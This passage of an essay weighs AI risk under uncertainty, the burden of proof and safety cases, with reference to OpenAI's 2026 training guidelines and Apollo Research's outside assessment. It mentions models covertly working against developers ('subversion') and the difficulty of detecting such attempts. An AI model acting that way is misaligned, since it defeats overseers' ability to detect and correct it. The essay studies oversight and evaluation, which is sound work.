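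She could always use the top of the range and pay up to $400. This is the cautious choice for the die, but it may not work for AI. If she knows almost nothing about what an AI system would do, she probably also knows little about whether containing it could cause another disaster. Both disasters may then have a Plausibility close to 100%, so caution gives her no reason to prefer either course. She could instead use the middle of the range and pay up to $250. But she would pay the same amount if she gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star, so she has gone back to a single probability. Lohn's main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, and he doesn't offer a rule for acting on a range.

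Combining several people's opinions requires further choices. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, based on evidence, one standard method gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

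A range does help Anna decide whether to look for more evidence. Suppose cancelling costs $350 and she can look at one more side first. If that side is blank, the top of her range falls to $300 and she shouldn't cancel. She couldn't have worked out from a single probability of 1/3 how much she could still learn. But she can postpone the decision only if nobody rolls the die in the meantime. With AI, containing a system for now may be the best way to postpone, because people can usually lift restrictions later but can't undo an existential catastrophe. They should decide in advance what evidence would be enough to justify lifting the restrictions, or they may postpone the decision indefinitely.

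### Who has to show what

The dispute over the burden of proof is partly about which end of such a range to act on. Suppose Anna can cancel the roll for $250. Given the same evidence, what she should do depends on who has the burden of proof. If people who fear a star have to show that there is danger, she should let the roll go ahead, because the evidence for a star supports an expected loss of only $100. If people who want to roll have to show that it is safe, she should cancel, because they can't rule out an expected loss of $400.

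In aviation and nuclear power, the people who run a system commonly have to argue that it is safe. They do this in a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that uses evidence to argue, in an organised way, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly describes an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because both tie safety to a context, a case made for one context may fail in another.

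On 9 September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on its most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear industries. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

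Some critics think OpenAI still has the wrong default. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan's complaint that the company assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan thinks it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz is less strict and would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage might be unlimited.

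The best argument for the opposite default is that much of the evidence about a new technology comes from using it. If developers had to show that a system was safe before using it, they might never be able to collect that evidence. Meanwhile, people would miss out on the system's benefits. These losses are easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients an unbuilt system would have cured. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, mentions scientific discovery, treatments for diseases and defence against cyber threats among the benefits of AI. Officials who can always demand more proof could also block anything they dislike.

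This argument is convincing for products whose failures are small enough to learn from, but much less so for a system whose first serious failure might be permanent, since the evidence would come too late to use. The rule already counts the lost benefits against containment, so someone who also requires critics to prove that there is danger counts those benefits twice.

A developer can show that a system is safe without proving it. The AI company Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee probably infeasible, and says that a safety case should instead give a clear and checkable argument, ideally for an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. If containing a system would cost 1% of the possible loss, its developer would have to show that the probability of disaster without containment is below 1%, assuming containment works. If the possible loss were only twice the cost, showing that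 the probability is below 50% would be enough. How much a developer should have to show therefore depends on what is at stake, and the developer of a harmless product would have to show little.

Asking developers for the evidence is also practical because they have it, and critics can hardly show that a system is dangerous if its developer won't let them examine it. In its November statement, OpenAI proposes that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves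 open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### The assumptions in a safety case

A safety case divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess some of the claims that matter to its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, lists the claims Apollo Research will examine. They concern *subversion*, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions.

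1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the assessors would have missed them. To support the fourth, the assessors might show that they can detect known cases. They would then have to assume that unknown cases resemble the known ones. They could support that assumption with further tests, but Sextus would want a reason to trust those tests too.

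Like the shipowner's reasoning, a safety case rests on starting assumptions. He assumed that the ship was still as strong as on her earlier voyages, that the builders had done good work, and that Providence would look after the passengers. An inspector could have checked the first two by examining the hull, but nobody could have checked the third before the ship sailed. An assumption is open to checking if the people who rely on it state it and can say what they would expect to find if it were false. Someone else must then be free to look, and the people in charge must be prepared to change their plans if it turns out to be false.

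OpenAI's September guidelines provide for some of this. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a second staff member writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. The shipowner had nobody whose job was to disagree with him. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case, and a discovery that might invalidate it triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

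Apollo, an outside assessor, will publish its findings, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may explain how these limits affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement, but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

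The hardest assumption to check in a safety case is that it covers every serious danger. MIRI objects that any list of warning signs will be incomplete, perhaps fatally, because an advanced AI system may do things nobody could have expected. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about OpenAI's way of listing the remaining risks. No test can directly check for a danger nobody has thought of, but developers could count how many of the past year's incidents involved dangers they had listed beforehand. If many did not, the present list probably has gaps too. If nearly all did, that would be some reassurance about next year's incidents, though much less about a system unlike any built before.
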